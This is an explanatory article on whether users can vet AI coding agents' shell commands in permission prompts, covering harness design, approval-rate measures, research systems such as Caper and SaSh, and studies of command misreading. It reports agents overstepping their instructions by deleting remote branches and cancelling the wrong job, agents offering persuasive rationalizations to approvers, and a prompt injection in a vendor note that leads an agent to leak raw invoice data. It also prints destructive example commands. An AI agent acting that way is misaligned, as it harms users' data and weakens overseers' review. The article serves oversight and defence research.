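# Can people vet an AI agent's actions by reading the exact command?

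## What a permission prompt shows and what review requires

AI agents that work on a computer often show a permission prompt, which asks the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. In Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding tools, the action is often a shell command, which is a line of text that tells the operating system to run one or more programs. The prompt shows the exact command, and the user allows or refuses it. This safeguard works only if the user can tell a harmful command from a harmless one by reading it.

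### Shells, agents and harnesses

A shell is a program that reads commands and carries them out. For example, typing `ls` and pressing Enter lists the files in the current folder. GNU's *What is a shell?*, a page of the manual for the common Linux shell Bash, calls a Unix shell "both a command interpreter and a programming language." The language has variables, loops and quoting rules, and users can save a series of commands in a file and run the file as a new command.

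The shell also rewrites a line before running it, so the program may not receive the same text that a person read. According to the Bash Reference Manual's *Shell Operation*, Bash breaks the line into words and operators, parses these into simple and compound commands, and then performs "expansions," which replace shorthand with the text it stands for. Given `ls *.txt`, the shell replaces `*.txt` with the names of all the .txt files in the folder before it starts `ls`.

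A pipeline is a chain of programs in which, according to GNU's *Pipelines*, "each command reads the previous command's output." In `ls | wc -l`, the vertical bar sends the list of files to `wc -l`, which counts the lines, so the result is the number of files in the folder.

A language model only produces text, so it cannot run any of this by itself. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of permission systems, uses "AI agent" for a system that combines a language model with ordinary software so that it can call external tools. That software is the harness. Anthropic uses the term for the layer that gives the model its tools and manages the text the model sees. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* separates the agent from the harness more strictly, defining the agent as the decision-making loop that the model drives and the harness as the scaffold around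 that loop.

The division between harness and model matters for permission prompts because the harness, not the model, shows the prompt and enforces the answer. Anthropic notes that instructions to the model affect what it tries to do but do not change what Claude Code allows.

### One prompt from proposal to execution

Suppose a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in a JavaScript project. To find out which tests fail, the model first proposes the command `npm test`. This command uses npm, a JavaScript package manager, to run whatever test script the project defines. The command has not run yet.

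The harness then checks the proposed command against rules that deny commands, rules that require asking the user, and rules that allow commands, in that order, and applies the first match. A fixed set of read-only commands, such as `ls`, runs without a prompt. `npm test` is not in that set, so in Manual mode the harness stops and asks the user. However, Anthropic now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode, where a second model, instead of the user, checks the actions.

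Anthropic's documentation reproduces a permission prompt titled "Bash command," which shows a description, "Run the test suite," and the command, `npm test`. The user then sees the question "Do you want to proceed?" with four possible answers: yes; yes, and stop asking about commands that begin with `npm test`; yes, and switch to auto mode; and no. The description is the model's own account of what it is doing, while the command is the text that the shell will receive.

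If the user picks the plain yes, the harness runs the command in the shell and returns the output to the model. In Anthropic's worked example of this task, three tests fail. The model then reads two source files, edits one and runs the tests again. Manual mode requires approval for shell commands and file edits but not for reading files in the project, so this small repair produces three prompts, two for the test runs and one for the edit.

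If the user picks no, the command does not run. If the user adds a comment, the model receives it as the reason for the refusal and continues the task. A no without a comment normally ends the model's turn.

Other products work similarly. Codex has an "approval policy" that, according to OpenAI, determines when the agent must ask for permission, such as before using the network or running a command outside a trusted set. Michael and Roesner tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 and found that four relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time, though not all of these prompts concerned shell commands.

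### Four steps of vetting

To catch a harmful command by reading it, a reviewer has to do four things. First, they have to look at the text. Then they have to parse it, identifying the programs it names and the options and files it gives them. From that, they have to infer what the command will change, read or send when it runs. Finally, they have to judge whether those effects fit the task they set.

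This division adapts an earlier one from Cranor's *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, which describes where a person's handling of a security message can fail. People may not notice the message, or may not pay attention to it for long enough. They may not understand it, or may understand it but not know what to do. They may also fail to apply what they know to the case in front of them.

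Cranor also separates warnings, which alert people to a hazard, from notices, which describe something and leave the evaluation to the reader. A permission prompt interrupts like a warning, since the agent waits until the user answers, but its content is closer to a notice. A prompt for `npm test` appears because the command isn't among those allowed to run without approval, not because anything has found it dangerous, so users can infer little about risk from seeing a prompt.

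Failure at any one of the steps defeats the review. The chance that a reviewer catches a harmful command by understanding it is a product:

P(catch) = P(look) × P(parse, having looked) × P(infer, having parsed) × P(judge correctly, having inferred)

A reviewer who gets each of the four steps right 90% of the time catches about 66% of harmful commands (0.9⁴), and one who gets each right 80% of the time catches about 41%. These rates are illustrative, but they show how a reviewer can do fairly well at every step and still miss many harmful commands.

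Printing the exact command directly helps the user with only one part of review, which is parsing the command. The user still has to read it and work out its effect, which depends partly on things outside the text, such as the script that `npm test` runs. To judge whether the command fits the task, the user has to rely on their own knowledge of what the task is.

A person can understand what a command does and still not know whether the user wanted it. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example from Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehavior. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a software project). The agent listed the branches on the remote server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them. A competent reader could tell from the command that it would delete branches from the server, but not whether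 the user meant those branches or only the copies on their own machine.

In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job," and the agent chose the job whose name matched best. A reviewer can easily read the job's name on the screen, but cannot tell whose work will stop without knowing who owns the job.

Practical advice to users assumes much of this. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists five questions to ask before approving a command that one did not write. What exact files, account or host does it touch? Does it name its target or use a broad wildcard? Is it reversible? Could it put a credential, such as a password, into the output? Could a read-only command get the same information? A reader can reliably answer only the wildcard question from the text alone. The others require knowledge of the programs, and usually of the machine as well. On supported prompts in Claude Code,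 users can press a key to see an explanation of the command and its risk without running it.

### The two approval rates

A reviewer can also stop a harmful command without understanding it, by refusing whatever looks unfamiliar. That counts as a success on the harmful commands. It has a cost on the harmless ones, and so any test of permission prompts needs two measures. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, define them for people who approve or refuse an agent's proposals:

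- The unsafe approval rate is the number of harmful proposals allowed, divided by the number of harmful proposals shown. Lower is better.
- The legitimate approval rate is the number of harmless proposals allowed, divided by the number of harmless proposals shown. Higher is better.

Take 100 prompts, of which 10 are harmful and 90 harmless, and four imaginary reviewers.

| Reviewer | Harmful allowed (of 10) | Harmless allowed (of 90) | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate |
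|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Allows everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 100% |
| Tosses a coin | 5 | 45 | 50% | 50% |
| Reads the commands | 2 | 81 | 20% | 90% |

A reviewer who refuses everything never approves an unsafe proposal, but the agent can then do nothing. Hossain and colleagues therefore report the approval rates for safe and unsafe proposals together. The difference between the two rates shows whether a reviewer can tell safe proposals from unsafe ones. It is zero for a reviewer who refuses everything, approves everything or tosses a coin, and 70 percentage points for the reviewer who reads the proposals.

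Counting correct answers is misleading when harmful proposals are rare. The reviewer who allows everything gets 90 of the 100 right, while the one who reads gets 89 (8 refusals and 81 approvals). The overall share of prompts that people approve is also a poor guide. The reader in the table approves 83 of 100, but that number means little unless someone has established how many of the 100 were harmful.

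Reviewers also have to decide what counts as harmful, and the command alone doesn't show that. Hossain and colleagues judge each proposal by the resources and recipients the user authorized and the outcomes the user ruled out. Deleting branches from a server is a violation in one task and the goal of another. The two kinds of error also differ in severity. Wrongly refusing a test run wastes about a minute, while wrongly approving a deletion can be permanent, so a display that lowers both error rates a little may still be worth having.

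### The case for showing the literal command

The best argument for showing the literal command is that every alternative requires the reviewer to trust somebody's account of it. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its description of the command will probably contain the same misunderstanding. If hostile text in a file has steered the agent, its description is no more trustworthy than its action. For this reason, Hossain and colleagues make it a design principle to show the actual tool, file and recipient as recorded by a trusted monitor, not as paraphrased by the agent. They also want the harness to check again if any of these details change after the review, which is possible only if the approval covers exact details.

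Anthropic reached a similar view when it built the model that checks actions in auto mode. That model sees the user's messages and the bare actions. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary because an agent can produce persuasive rationalizations, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action earlier. The checker did worse on a test set of actions that went beyond what users had asked for when Anthropic left in the agent's messages and tool output. The test involved a model rather than a person reading commands, but Anthropic's tentative explanation, that a shorter record leaves less room for the agent's framing, could well hold for human readers.

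Cranor would take people out of security decisions wherever software can do the job, but makes an exception for tasks that depend on context a computer can't easily be given. A user knows which database is live and which branches belong to a colleague. With that knowledge, a user who reads exactly what the agent proposes to do may immediately see a problem that no automatic check could. Anthropic has moved most of its users away from manual review, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) it still advises them to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

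### The case against

Cranor lists things that help people understand a security message, including short sentences without jargon, familiar symbols and unambiguous statements about risk. A shell command offers none of these to someone who does not know the shell, and more and more people who use agents do not write code for a living. For them, an exact command may be worse than a rough description, because it seems to disclose what the agent will do but they cannot understand it.

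The prompts are also frequent. Anthropic estimates that developers make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day in response to them, often in the middle of a project. Anthropic gave that estimate while arguing for auto mode, but it is plausible given that one small repair produced three prompts. According to Cranor, frequent interruptions over minor risks tend to teach people to ignore similar messages about serious ones. If so, each harmless `npm test` that a user approves makes them slightly more likely to approve the next dangerous command.

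In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) object on principle to having a person review every action. They imagine an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If the leader reviewed every action properly, the agent would only be submitting single decisions for approval, which would defeat the purpose of having it. They would rather have the user set rules and limits beforehand, including conditions under which the agent must stop and hand over to a person. Their objection is therefore to asking about everything, and it leaves room for asking about a few things that matter.

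The hardest objection to answer is that the exact command can leave out information the reviewer needs. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the outside auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user permits the tool, the recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary. The prompt is accurate, but approving it would send the auditor raw rows when the user had allowed only summary totals.

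An expert with unlimited time would approve that request as readily as a novice would. Neither training nor fewer prompts would help, because the fact that matters lies several steps back in the agent's work. Defenders of showing the exact command can reply that many harmful proposals are visible in the text, as a deletion aimed at the wrong folder often is. How much protection the display gives depends on how many of the harmful actions agents propose are visible in the command, and on how many people are still reading when one appears.

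## What the text of a command can and cannot reveal

Even a reviewer who knows every shell command and option may be unable to tell whether a command is safe, because its effect also depends on the machine where it runs. People also misread commands, but this limit would apply even if they never did.

### Same command, different effects

In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asks an agent to remove a project's build files and compile the project again. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. Make builds software by following instructions in the project's Makefile, where each named set of instructions is a "target." `make clean` runs the target named `clean`, and `&&` means that the second `make`, which builds the project, runs only if the first succeeds.

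Whoever writes the Makefile decides what `clean` does. By convention, it removes files that the build can produce again. In one of the two workspaces that Wu and colleagues describe, it deletes only `build/`. In the other, it deletes `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, which holds the project's history. A permission prompt would show the same text in both workspaces.

More generally, the effect of a command is a function E(c, w) of its text c and the state w of the machine, which includes the files, the variables and the installed programs. A reviewer who sees only c allows it with some probability a(c), and that probability can't depend on w. If the command is harmful in one workspace and harmless in another, then for this pair

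unsafe approval rate = legitimate approval rate = a(c)

The difference between the two rates is zero, as it would be if the reviewer decided by tossing a coin. The reviewer may know from experience that nearly all `clean` targets are harmless, which is a good reason to allow the command. But a reviewer who always allows it for that reason will also allow the rare harmful one.

This argument applies only to a reviewer who has just the command's text. Anyone can open the Makefile before answering, and in this example that would quickly show what the command does. Checking is harder when the Makefile calls a script that calls another script, or runs a compiled program whose source code isn't available.

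Commands that send data over the network have a similar problem. *FLOWSH* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) points out that fetching a page from a public website is usually acceptable, unless the address contains confidential data. If a program builds the address while it runs, a reviewer cannot tell from the command whether the address will contain such data.

### Deletions that depend on a variable

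In 2015, a bug in the Linux updater for Steam, Valve's game store, deleted users' files far outside Steam's own folder. The destructive line was:

`rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`

Here `rm` deletes, `-r` extends the deletion to folders and everything in them, and `-f` suppresses confirmation prompts. Before `rm` starts, the shell replaces `$STEAMROOT` with the value of that variable and `*` with the names of the items in the resulting folder. If the value is `/opt/steam`, the line empties Steam's folder. If the value is empty, the folder becomes `/`, the top of the file system, and the line deletes everything the user has permission to delete.

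The script set `$STEAMROOT` more than 340 lines before the deletion, by trying to switch to its own folder and print that folder's location. If a user started the script without giving a path, the switch failed, the script printed nothing, and the variable stayed empty. Someone who read only the deletion command could see that its target depended on `$STEAMROOT`, but not what the target would be.

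If a path in an agent's command contains a variable, a permission prompt that shows the command exactly as written will show the variable's name but not its value. The value may come from an earlier command or from the machine's settings. The user can refuse and ask the agent to write out the full path, or print the value first, but both require more than reading the prompt.

Even when the text contains everything that matters, a safe command and a dangerous one can differ by a single character. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) compares two attempts to repair the Steam script. Both check whether the folder is the top of the file system before deleting anything. The safe one deletes only if the folder is not the top (`!=`), and the dangerous one deletes only if it is (`=`).

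### Rice's theorem

Even if a reviewer has everything, including the Makefile, every script and the value of every variable, no tool can always determine correctly whether a command will do harm. This follows from Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation.

Rice's theorem concerns what a program does, not how its text looks. Checking whether a script contains the letters `rm` is easy, but no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it deletes the source folder. The same is true of any other behavior that some programs have and others lack.

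A procedure that could always tell from a script's text whether it will delete a folder would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Take any program P that touches no files, and write a script that runs P and then deletes the source folder. The script deletes the folder if and only if P finishes, so the procedure would also determine whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do that. Course notes from Georgia Tech use a similar construction to show that no tool can always tell whether a variable in a program keeps a constant value.

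The reviewer in the Makefile example lacked information, but the theorem shows that even a checker with all the information can't be right about every program. The theorem covers any procedure that someone could write down as rules, including rules for a person to follow.

Many individual commands are still easy to judge, and a tool can be useful without answering every question. A handout from King's College London explains that program analysis gets around the problem by allowing a third answer, "don't know," alongside yes and no. A checker that always answered "don't know" would never be wrong, so a checker's usefulness depends on how often it can answer yes or no.

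Another option is *sound* analysis, which lists every effect that a program could have, but may also list some that it can't. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) explains that the analyzer runs the program on summaries of values instead of real values, so one pattern can stand for many possible file paths. If the list contains no deletions, the program won't delete anything.

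A course at Brown University adds two options. One is to restrict the language, since the theorem doesn't hold for languages too simple to express every possible computation. The other is to observe programs as they run, which is especially promising for permission prompts because the theorem's difficulty comes from programs that may run forever. One can find out whether a command deletes a folder *within the next minute* by running it for a minute in an identical copy of the workspace.

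### Two partial checkers

*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, presents SaSh, a tool that looks for destructive bugs in shell scripts before anyone runs them. It simulates a script with symbols in place of unknown values. In the Steam script, it follows what happens if the change of folder succeeds and if it fails. If the change fails, SaSh finds that the variable is empty and that the later deletion would start at the top of the file system. It finds this bug in the full 450-line updater in 4.8 seconds.

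In tests on 61 real programs with 116 documented bugs, SaSh found 115 of the bugs and raised no false alarms about them in the corrected versions. ShellCheck, a widely used tool that looks for suspicious patterns in the text, gave a relevant warning for 42. SaSh has also found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects.

The one bug it missed was in a script that deleted a folder the user had named. Lazarek and colleagues say that whether this deletion is a bug depends on what the developer intended, because deleting a folder that the user names is usually correct. An analysis of only the script's effects therefore could not classify it.

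SaSh finds so many bugs with so few false alarms partly because it makes optimistic assumptions. It generally assumes that commands succeed, and it treats any command it has no specification for as having no effect. These assumptions are sensible for a tool that looks for bugs, but they mean that a harmful script can pass without a warning.

*What You Approve Is What Executes* (Weng, 2026) describes a cautious prototype that analyzes the command itself instead of relying on the agent's description, and also opens local scripts that the command runs. If the prototype can't determine what a command does, it marks the command "uninspectable" and asks the user. Weng tested it on 28,798 ordinary commands from a community collection of usage examples for common tools. It marked 87.0% of them uninspectable and let only 4.1% through without a prompt.

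The prototype marked 83.4% uninspectable only because the tool was missing from its list of trusted tools. A person who knew those tools could judge many of the commands from the text, so it would be wrong to conclude that 87% of commands are unreadable. The result does show that a cautious checker can clear few commands unless somebody has first specified what each program does.

Adding more tools to the trusted list would reduce unnecessary prompts but let more misuse through. Weng also tested the prototype on 1,330 commands that misuse ordinary Unix programs. It flagged 90.0% and let 10.0% through without a warning, and every command it missed used a trusted tool. Of the 1,197 commands it flagged, it flagged 792 only because it could not inspect them, and it identified a specific danger in the other 405.

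### Faithful displays and understood displays

Weng distinguishes a faithful display, which shows the action that will run, from one that the user understands. The prototype aims only for a faithful display. A display helps only if it matches what runs, but a user can see the exact command and still not know what it means. Weng leaves the problem of user understanding to studies with human subjects.

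Someone can understand a command and still not know what it will do. To find out which files `make clean && make` will delete, they have to read the Makefile or look at the result of running the command.

### The Caper study

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that examines the result of running a command. When an agent proposes a command, Caper saves a snapshot of the workspace, which sits in an isolated container, and runs the command there with the network off. It records what the command does and condenses this into an effects report, which lists changed files, attempted connections, output and any reading of passwords or other protected data. For small text files, the report includes a diff.

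A language model then compares the report with the user's task. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why, so it can try something safer.

To test whether approvers can detect harm that isn't visible in the command, Wu and colleagues created 102 dangerous tasks from 13 small software projects. In each task, the user asks the agent to do something ordinary by running a tool, such as deploying a project with `./run.sh`. The tool does the job but also deletes or overwrites a file the user never mentioned. Depending on the task, the tool is a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program.

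Each dangerous task has a "safe twin" with the same request, files and command. Only the tool's code differs, and the twin's code is harmless. An approver that blocks the dangerous command out of general suspicion will tend to block the twin too. Wu and colleagues checked that the tasks were fair by giving two models the full code and a full list of the file changes. Both models judged the tasks correctly in all 1,224 calls.

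They compared Caper with six existing systems. CARE applies fixed rules to the command and refers unclear cases to a model. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are models trained to spot unsafe requests or actions. Claude Code's auto mode combines rules with a model. YoloFS lets every command run, then shows the agent a summary of its file changes and lets it undo them. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash throughout.

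| System | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Tasks where it blocked the harmful command | Safe twins it blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval | 71.6% | – | – |
| CARE | 69.6% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 94.1% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 62.7% | 14.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 67.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 35.3% | – | – |
| Caper | 7.8% | 84.3% | 1.0% |

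The five systems that judge text blocked harmful commands and their harmless twins at almost identical rates, as one would expect if the text doesn't distinguish them. Making such a system stricter would mostly raise both rates. More harm remained with TS-Guard than with no approval step at all. TS-Guard blocked 38.9% of all the commands it checked in these tests but rarely blocked the harmful ones, so it may have stopped the agent from inspecting tools or repairing damage.

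YoloFS did better because it shows actual changes, but it relies on the agent to notice that something is wrong. The agent undid changes in 66 of the 102 dangerous runs, and only 3 of those ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing.

These tasks were designed to hide harm, so they can't show how often real commands hide it. Wu and colleagues also used 682 tasks from SABER, a benchmark that covers many kinds of harm, including leaked credentials, deleted data and weakened security settings. Without approval, 19.7% of these tasks ended in harm. The five text-based systems reduced this to between 14.8% and 18.8%, and Caper reduced it to 6.7%. But Caper also interfered with some legitimate work. The agent safely completed 48.6% of the tasks with Caper and 57.4% without any approval.

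All the approvers in this study were models, so the comparison measures what can be learned from a command's text and from its effects. It does not measure how well people read either. A person who sees only the command has no more information about the hidden code than the text-based systems had. Tests on people are needed to find out whether they make good use of an effects report.

### Predicted and observed effects

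Wu and colleagues also varied what Caper's approver could see on the tasks with hidden harm.

| What the approver saw | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins it blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue, including the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

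Given only the command, the approver blocked every safe twin in which the agent ran a script or compiled program directly, as `./run.sh` or `./tool`, but only 3 of the 52 in which the agent ran `make go`. The tools were all harmless, so the approver was reacting to the form of the command. It apparently treated unknown programs as suspicious and build targets as routine. People may well do the same, which would help them little here, since the `make` targets hid the same kinds of harm as the scripts.

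A model predicted each command's effects by reading the command and the files it referred to, up to three levels deep. Giving the approver these predictions prevented about as much harm as giving it the effects observed by running the command. The gap between 3.9% and 7.8% is four tasks, and each system ran each task only once. But the approver still blocked 61.8% of the safe twins when it had a prediction, compared with 1.0% when it had observed effects.

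Some of that caution was unavoidable, because the model couldn't read compiled programs. The approver blocked every harmless one. But it also blocked 46.2% of the harmless scripts, which the model could read in full. Wu and colleagues explain that a prediction leaves the approver uncertain. A record of what happened removes much of that uncertainty, at least for the run that produced it.

The approver did at least as well when it saw only the command and its observed effects as when it also saw the full dialogue. This is probably because of how the tasks were designed, since wiping a source file during a deployment looks wrong even without the dialogue. But to judge an agent that deletes branches from a server, the approver would need to know what the user had asked for.

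Better evidence did not make up for poor judgment, either. When Wu and colleagues used a weaker model as the approver, showing it the observed effects cut the share of safe twins it blocked from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. It seems that the weaker model had prevented some harm only because it blocked so much, and that the effects report made it less likely to block harmful commands too.

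Caper has several other limits, most of them stated in the paper. It has to run the command for real, and restoring a snapshot can't recall a message or undo a change on somebody else's server. Caper therefore switches the network off, but some commands need it. Caper's report also describes a single run, and a program that depends on the time, on chance or on its surroundings may behave differently the next time. The tests include no attacker who knows about Caper and tries to get around it. They also leave out the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex.

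Flowsh, a system by Kim and colleagues, also watches commands as they run instead of predicting their effects, but it handles the network differently. It tracks which data a command has read, holds back file changes that would break its rules, and stops a forbidden network request before it leaves the machine. The user can then approve the changes or let the agent try that destination again. In tests on office-type tasks, Flowsh required 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task than a permissive sandbox that required approval for every action it couldn't guarantee was safe, but the share of tasks completed fell by 7.9 percentage points.

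### Commands whose text is enough

A reader can tell what many simple commands do from their text alone. For example, `rm notes.txt` deletes notes.txt from the current folder. The specification of `rm` in SaSh is short. Before the command runs, a file exists at the given path, and if the command succeeds, that file is gone. This effect doesn't depend on what the file contains or what else is in the workspace.

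This command is easy to judge because it contains no variable or wildcard for the shell to fill in, and because `rm` always does the same job without running any code from the project. `make clean && make` also contains no variable or wildcard, but it does run code from the project. OpenAI's *Rules*, a page of the Codex documentation, explains that Codex splits a chain of commands and checks each part separately only if the chain consists of plain words joined by simple operators. Codex doesn't try to interpret variables, wildcards or redirections. `make clean && make` meets that standard, so Codex can establish exactly which two commands it contains, but what they will do depends on the Makefile.

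Even exact parsing is difficult. Joshi (2026) states in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* that a harness should approve a shell command automatically only if it parses the command exactly as the shell will. Joshi's own harness fails that item on the paper's checklist.

Anthropic relies on both properties for the read-only commands, such as `cat` and `grep`, that Claude Code runs without asking for approval. In Manual mode, Claude Code does ask when a command's surroundings could change its effect. For example, it asks about a `find` command with an unquoted wildcard, because the shell could turn the wildcard into an option that deletes files. It also asks before the agent moves to another folder and runs `git` there, because that folder may contain programs that `git` starts automatically. Claude Code also asks about any command it can't fully parse.

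Someone who reads `rm notes.txt` still has to know which folder the agent is in, whether `rm` is the standard program, and whether anyone needs the file. These questions are much easier to answer than the question of what an unfamiliar Makefile will do, and an agent can often choose a command that raises only such questions. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, the agent tried to deploy a project by running a compiled program, `./tool`, which also overwrote a source file. After Caper blocked it, the agent read a deployment script in the project and then ran `cp -r src/. staging/`, which copies the contents of one named folder into another.

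## How well people read commands and code

When a command's text shows what it will do, catching a harmful command depends on whether the reviewer reads it correctly. Researchers have rarely measured how well people read shell commands. Horowitz and Heer (*ShellVis*, 2026) looked for formal studies of the difficulties people have with shell scripts and found none. Most of the evidence comes from people writing commands or reading program code.

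Horowitz and Heer interviewed seven people who had used the shell for 1 to 20 years. Their most common complaint was that they forget how to do things. One constantly looks up keywords despite having written them "time and time again." Several described disasters, and one had become "extremely paranoid" after seeing files disappear. The interviews don't establish how common these problems are, because the seven were volunteers from social media. But people who forget what an option is called may also forget what it means when they see it in a prompt.

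### One command, part by part

The following command deletes temporary files whose names end in `.tmp`:

`find . -name "*.tmp" -delete`

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `find` | Go through a folder and everything inside it |
| `.` | Start in the current folder |
| `-name` | Test the name of each item |
| `"*.tmp"` | The pattern to test for, which is any name ending in `.tmp` |
| `-delete` | Delete the item |

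The quotation marks stop the shell from replacing the pattern with file names before `find` starts. For each item, `find` then runs the tests and actions from left to right, stopping at the first one that fails. It deletes `draft.tmp` because that file passes the name test, but it never reaches `-delete` for `notes.txt`, which fails the test.

Now consider the same five parts in a different order:

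`find . -delete -name "*.tmp"`

`find` now reaches `-delete` first, so it deletes each item before checking its name. The command deletes everything in the current folder, including its subfolders. The GNU `find` manual warns about this order.

A reader can know what all five parts mean and still think the two commands do the same thing. In many programs, the order of options doesn't matter. For example, `ls -l -a` and `ls -a -l` both list all files in detail. Someone who has learned that rule from other programs will misread `find`, and nothing on the screen will show them that order matters there.

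Each program, rather than the shell, interprets its own options. Schröder and Cito (2020), in *An Empirical Investigation of Command-Line Customization*, analyzed 2.2 million user-defined shell shortcuts and found a wide variety of option styles. Some programs take options with one dash, some with two and some with none. The same letter can also mean different things in different programs. `rm -r` deletes a folder and its contents, while `sort -r` sorts in reverse order.

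Punctuation causes similar problems. In each row of this table, the two commands differ by only a few characters.

| Command | Similar command | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| `rm "old notes.txt"` | `rm old notes.txt` | The first deletes one file. The second deletes two, `old` and `notes.txt`. |
| `echo "$HOME"` | `echo '$HOME'` | The first prints the location of the user's home folder. The second prints the characters `$HOME`. |
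| `sort names.txt >> list.txt` | `sort names.txt > list.txt` | The first adds the sorted names to the end of `list.txt`. The second replaces whatever `list.txt` contained. |
| `cd build && rm *.o` | `cd build; rm *.o` | The first deletes files only if it succeeds in moving to the `build` folder. The second deletes them even if the move fails, and so possibly in the wrong folder. |

None of these rules is difficult. But a reader has to remember the right one and also notice the character that it applies to.

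### Pipelines and memory

A pipeline adds another difficulty, because the reader must track what each program passes to the next. In `sort names.txt | head | lpr`, `sort` puts the lines of the file in order, `head` keeps the first ten and `lpr` sends them to the printer. If `head` came first, the printer would get the first ten lines of the original file, sorted.

Doane, Pellegrino and Klatzky (1990), in *Expertise in a Computer Operating System*, tested users of Unix, the family of systems the shell comes from, on understanding and writing commands. Only the experts could write commands that joined several programs with pipes or similar symbols, although the less experienced users knew the individual commands.

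In *Action Planning*, by Doane, Kintsch and Polson, the novices had used Unix for 8 months on average, the intermediates for 2 years and the experts for 5 years. All had taken a course that taught pipes and required them for homework. The novices and intermediates could write several separate commands that were as long as the pipelines, so length alone doesn't explain the failures. The pipelines differed in that each part depended on the part before it.

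In a second paper, *Action Planning*, Doane, McNamara and colleagues (1991) gave 22 students 21 problems of this kind and showed them a series of hints after wrong answers. Hints about which commands and symbols to use helped the less experienced students, but they also needed a hint about the order of the parts, which Doane and colleagues suggest reduced the load on their memory. The students generally knew the commands better than they knew which ones could pass their output to another.

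These experiments probably exaggerate the difficulty of pipelines, because students were marked wrong if their command worked but used more keystrokes than necessary. Reading a pipeline should also be easier than writing one, since a permission prompt shows all the parts in the right order. But the reader still has to work out what each part passes to the next, which many people who had studied pipes found hard.

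### Encoded text

Some text contains all the information a reader needs in a form almost nobody can read. For example, the command `echo aGVsbG8= | base64 -d` prints the word "hello." The string `aGVsbG8=` is that word in Base64, a standard way of writing any data with 64 common characters. Each character represents six bits of data, and the equals sign at the end is padding.

Small changes in the original text are hard to interpret in the encoded version. "Hello" becomes `SGVsbG8=`, and "help" becomes `aGVscA==`. A reader who knows the shell will see that the command decodes and prints some text, but will not know what the text is. Expertise helps them recognize that they can't read it, so they can refuse the command and ask the agent for a plain version.

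Deng, Li and colleagues (2024) assume in *RACONTEUR* that security analysts can decode a disguised command once they recognize that it is disguised. That is reasonable for an analyst investigating an alert, who has tools and time, but a developer who wants to get on with a project has less of both. Since decoding is mechanical, the agent's harness could do it for the developer.

### Explanation tools

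Several tools explain commands to people who can't read them. Horowitz and Heer describe one, explainshell, which splits a command into pieces and shows the relevant part of the manual for each. That would help someone who has forgotten what `-name` does. But the manual has one entry for `-delete`, so such a tool would show the same text for both of the `find` commands above. The reader would have to work out how the order of the pieces changes what the command does.

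A language model can explain a command as a whole. Deng and colleagues trained one, RACONTEUR, to explain commands to security analysts. They showed 52 computer science students 40 commands, half of them malicious, with explanations from RACONTEUR and three general-purpose models. The students rated how well each explanation helped them understand the command and decide whether it was malicious. They rated RACONTEUR's explanations highest for the malicious commands.

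The students rated the explanations but did not have to judge the commands. Someone can find an explanation helpful and still reach the wrong conclusion about the command. Deng and colleagues also had a model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, use the explanations to sort commands into malicious and harmless ones. With RACONTEUR's explanations, it caught 79.2% of the malicious commands. A newer model might do better with the same explanations.

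*Bash-Commenter* (2026) has a similar gap. It had 24 professionals with more than five years of Bash experience rate comments that models had written to explain 300 commands and scripts. The scores measure the quality of the comments, not whether they helped anyone read the code correctly.

### Small patterns that people misread

Experiments on program code measure reading more directly, because researchers can ask people what a piece of code will do and check their answers. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) looked for very small patterns that cause errors, which they call "atoms of confusion." They took candidates from code known to be confusing, including winners of a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. They then tested 73 people on short pieces of code with these patterns and on equivalent code without them. People misunderstood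 the versions with the patterns significantly more often.

Misleading indentation is one such pattern, described in *Fixation-related potentials reveal that confusing program code elicits a late frontal positivity* (2024). Here is an example in C:

```
R = 0;
if (A)
    if (B)
        R = 3;
else
    R = 7;
```

C ignores indentation and attaches `else` to the nearest `if`. When A is false, the program therefore skips both the second `if` and the `else`, and R stays 0. The layout suggests instead that `else` belongs to the first `if`, which would set R to 7. Like the second `find` command, this code is unambiguous to the computer but looks as if it does something else.

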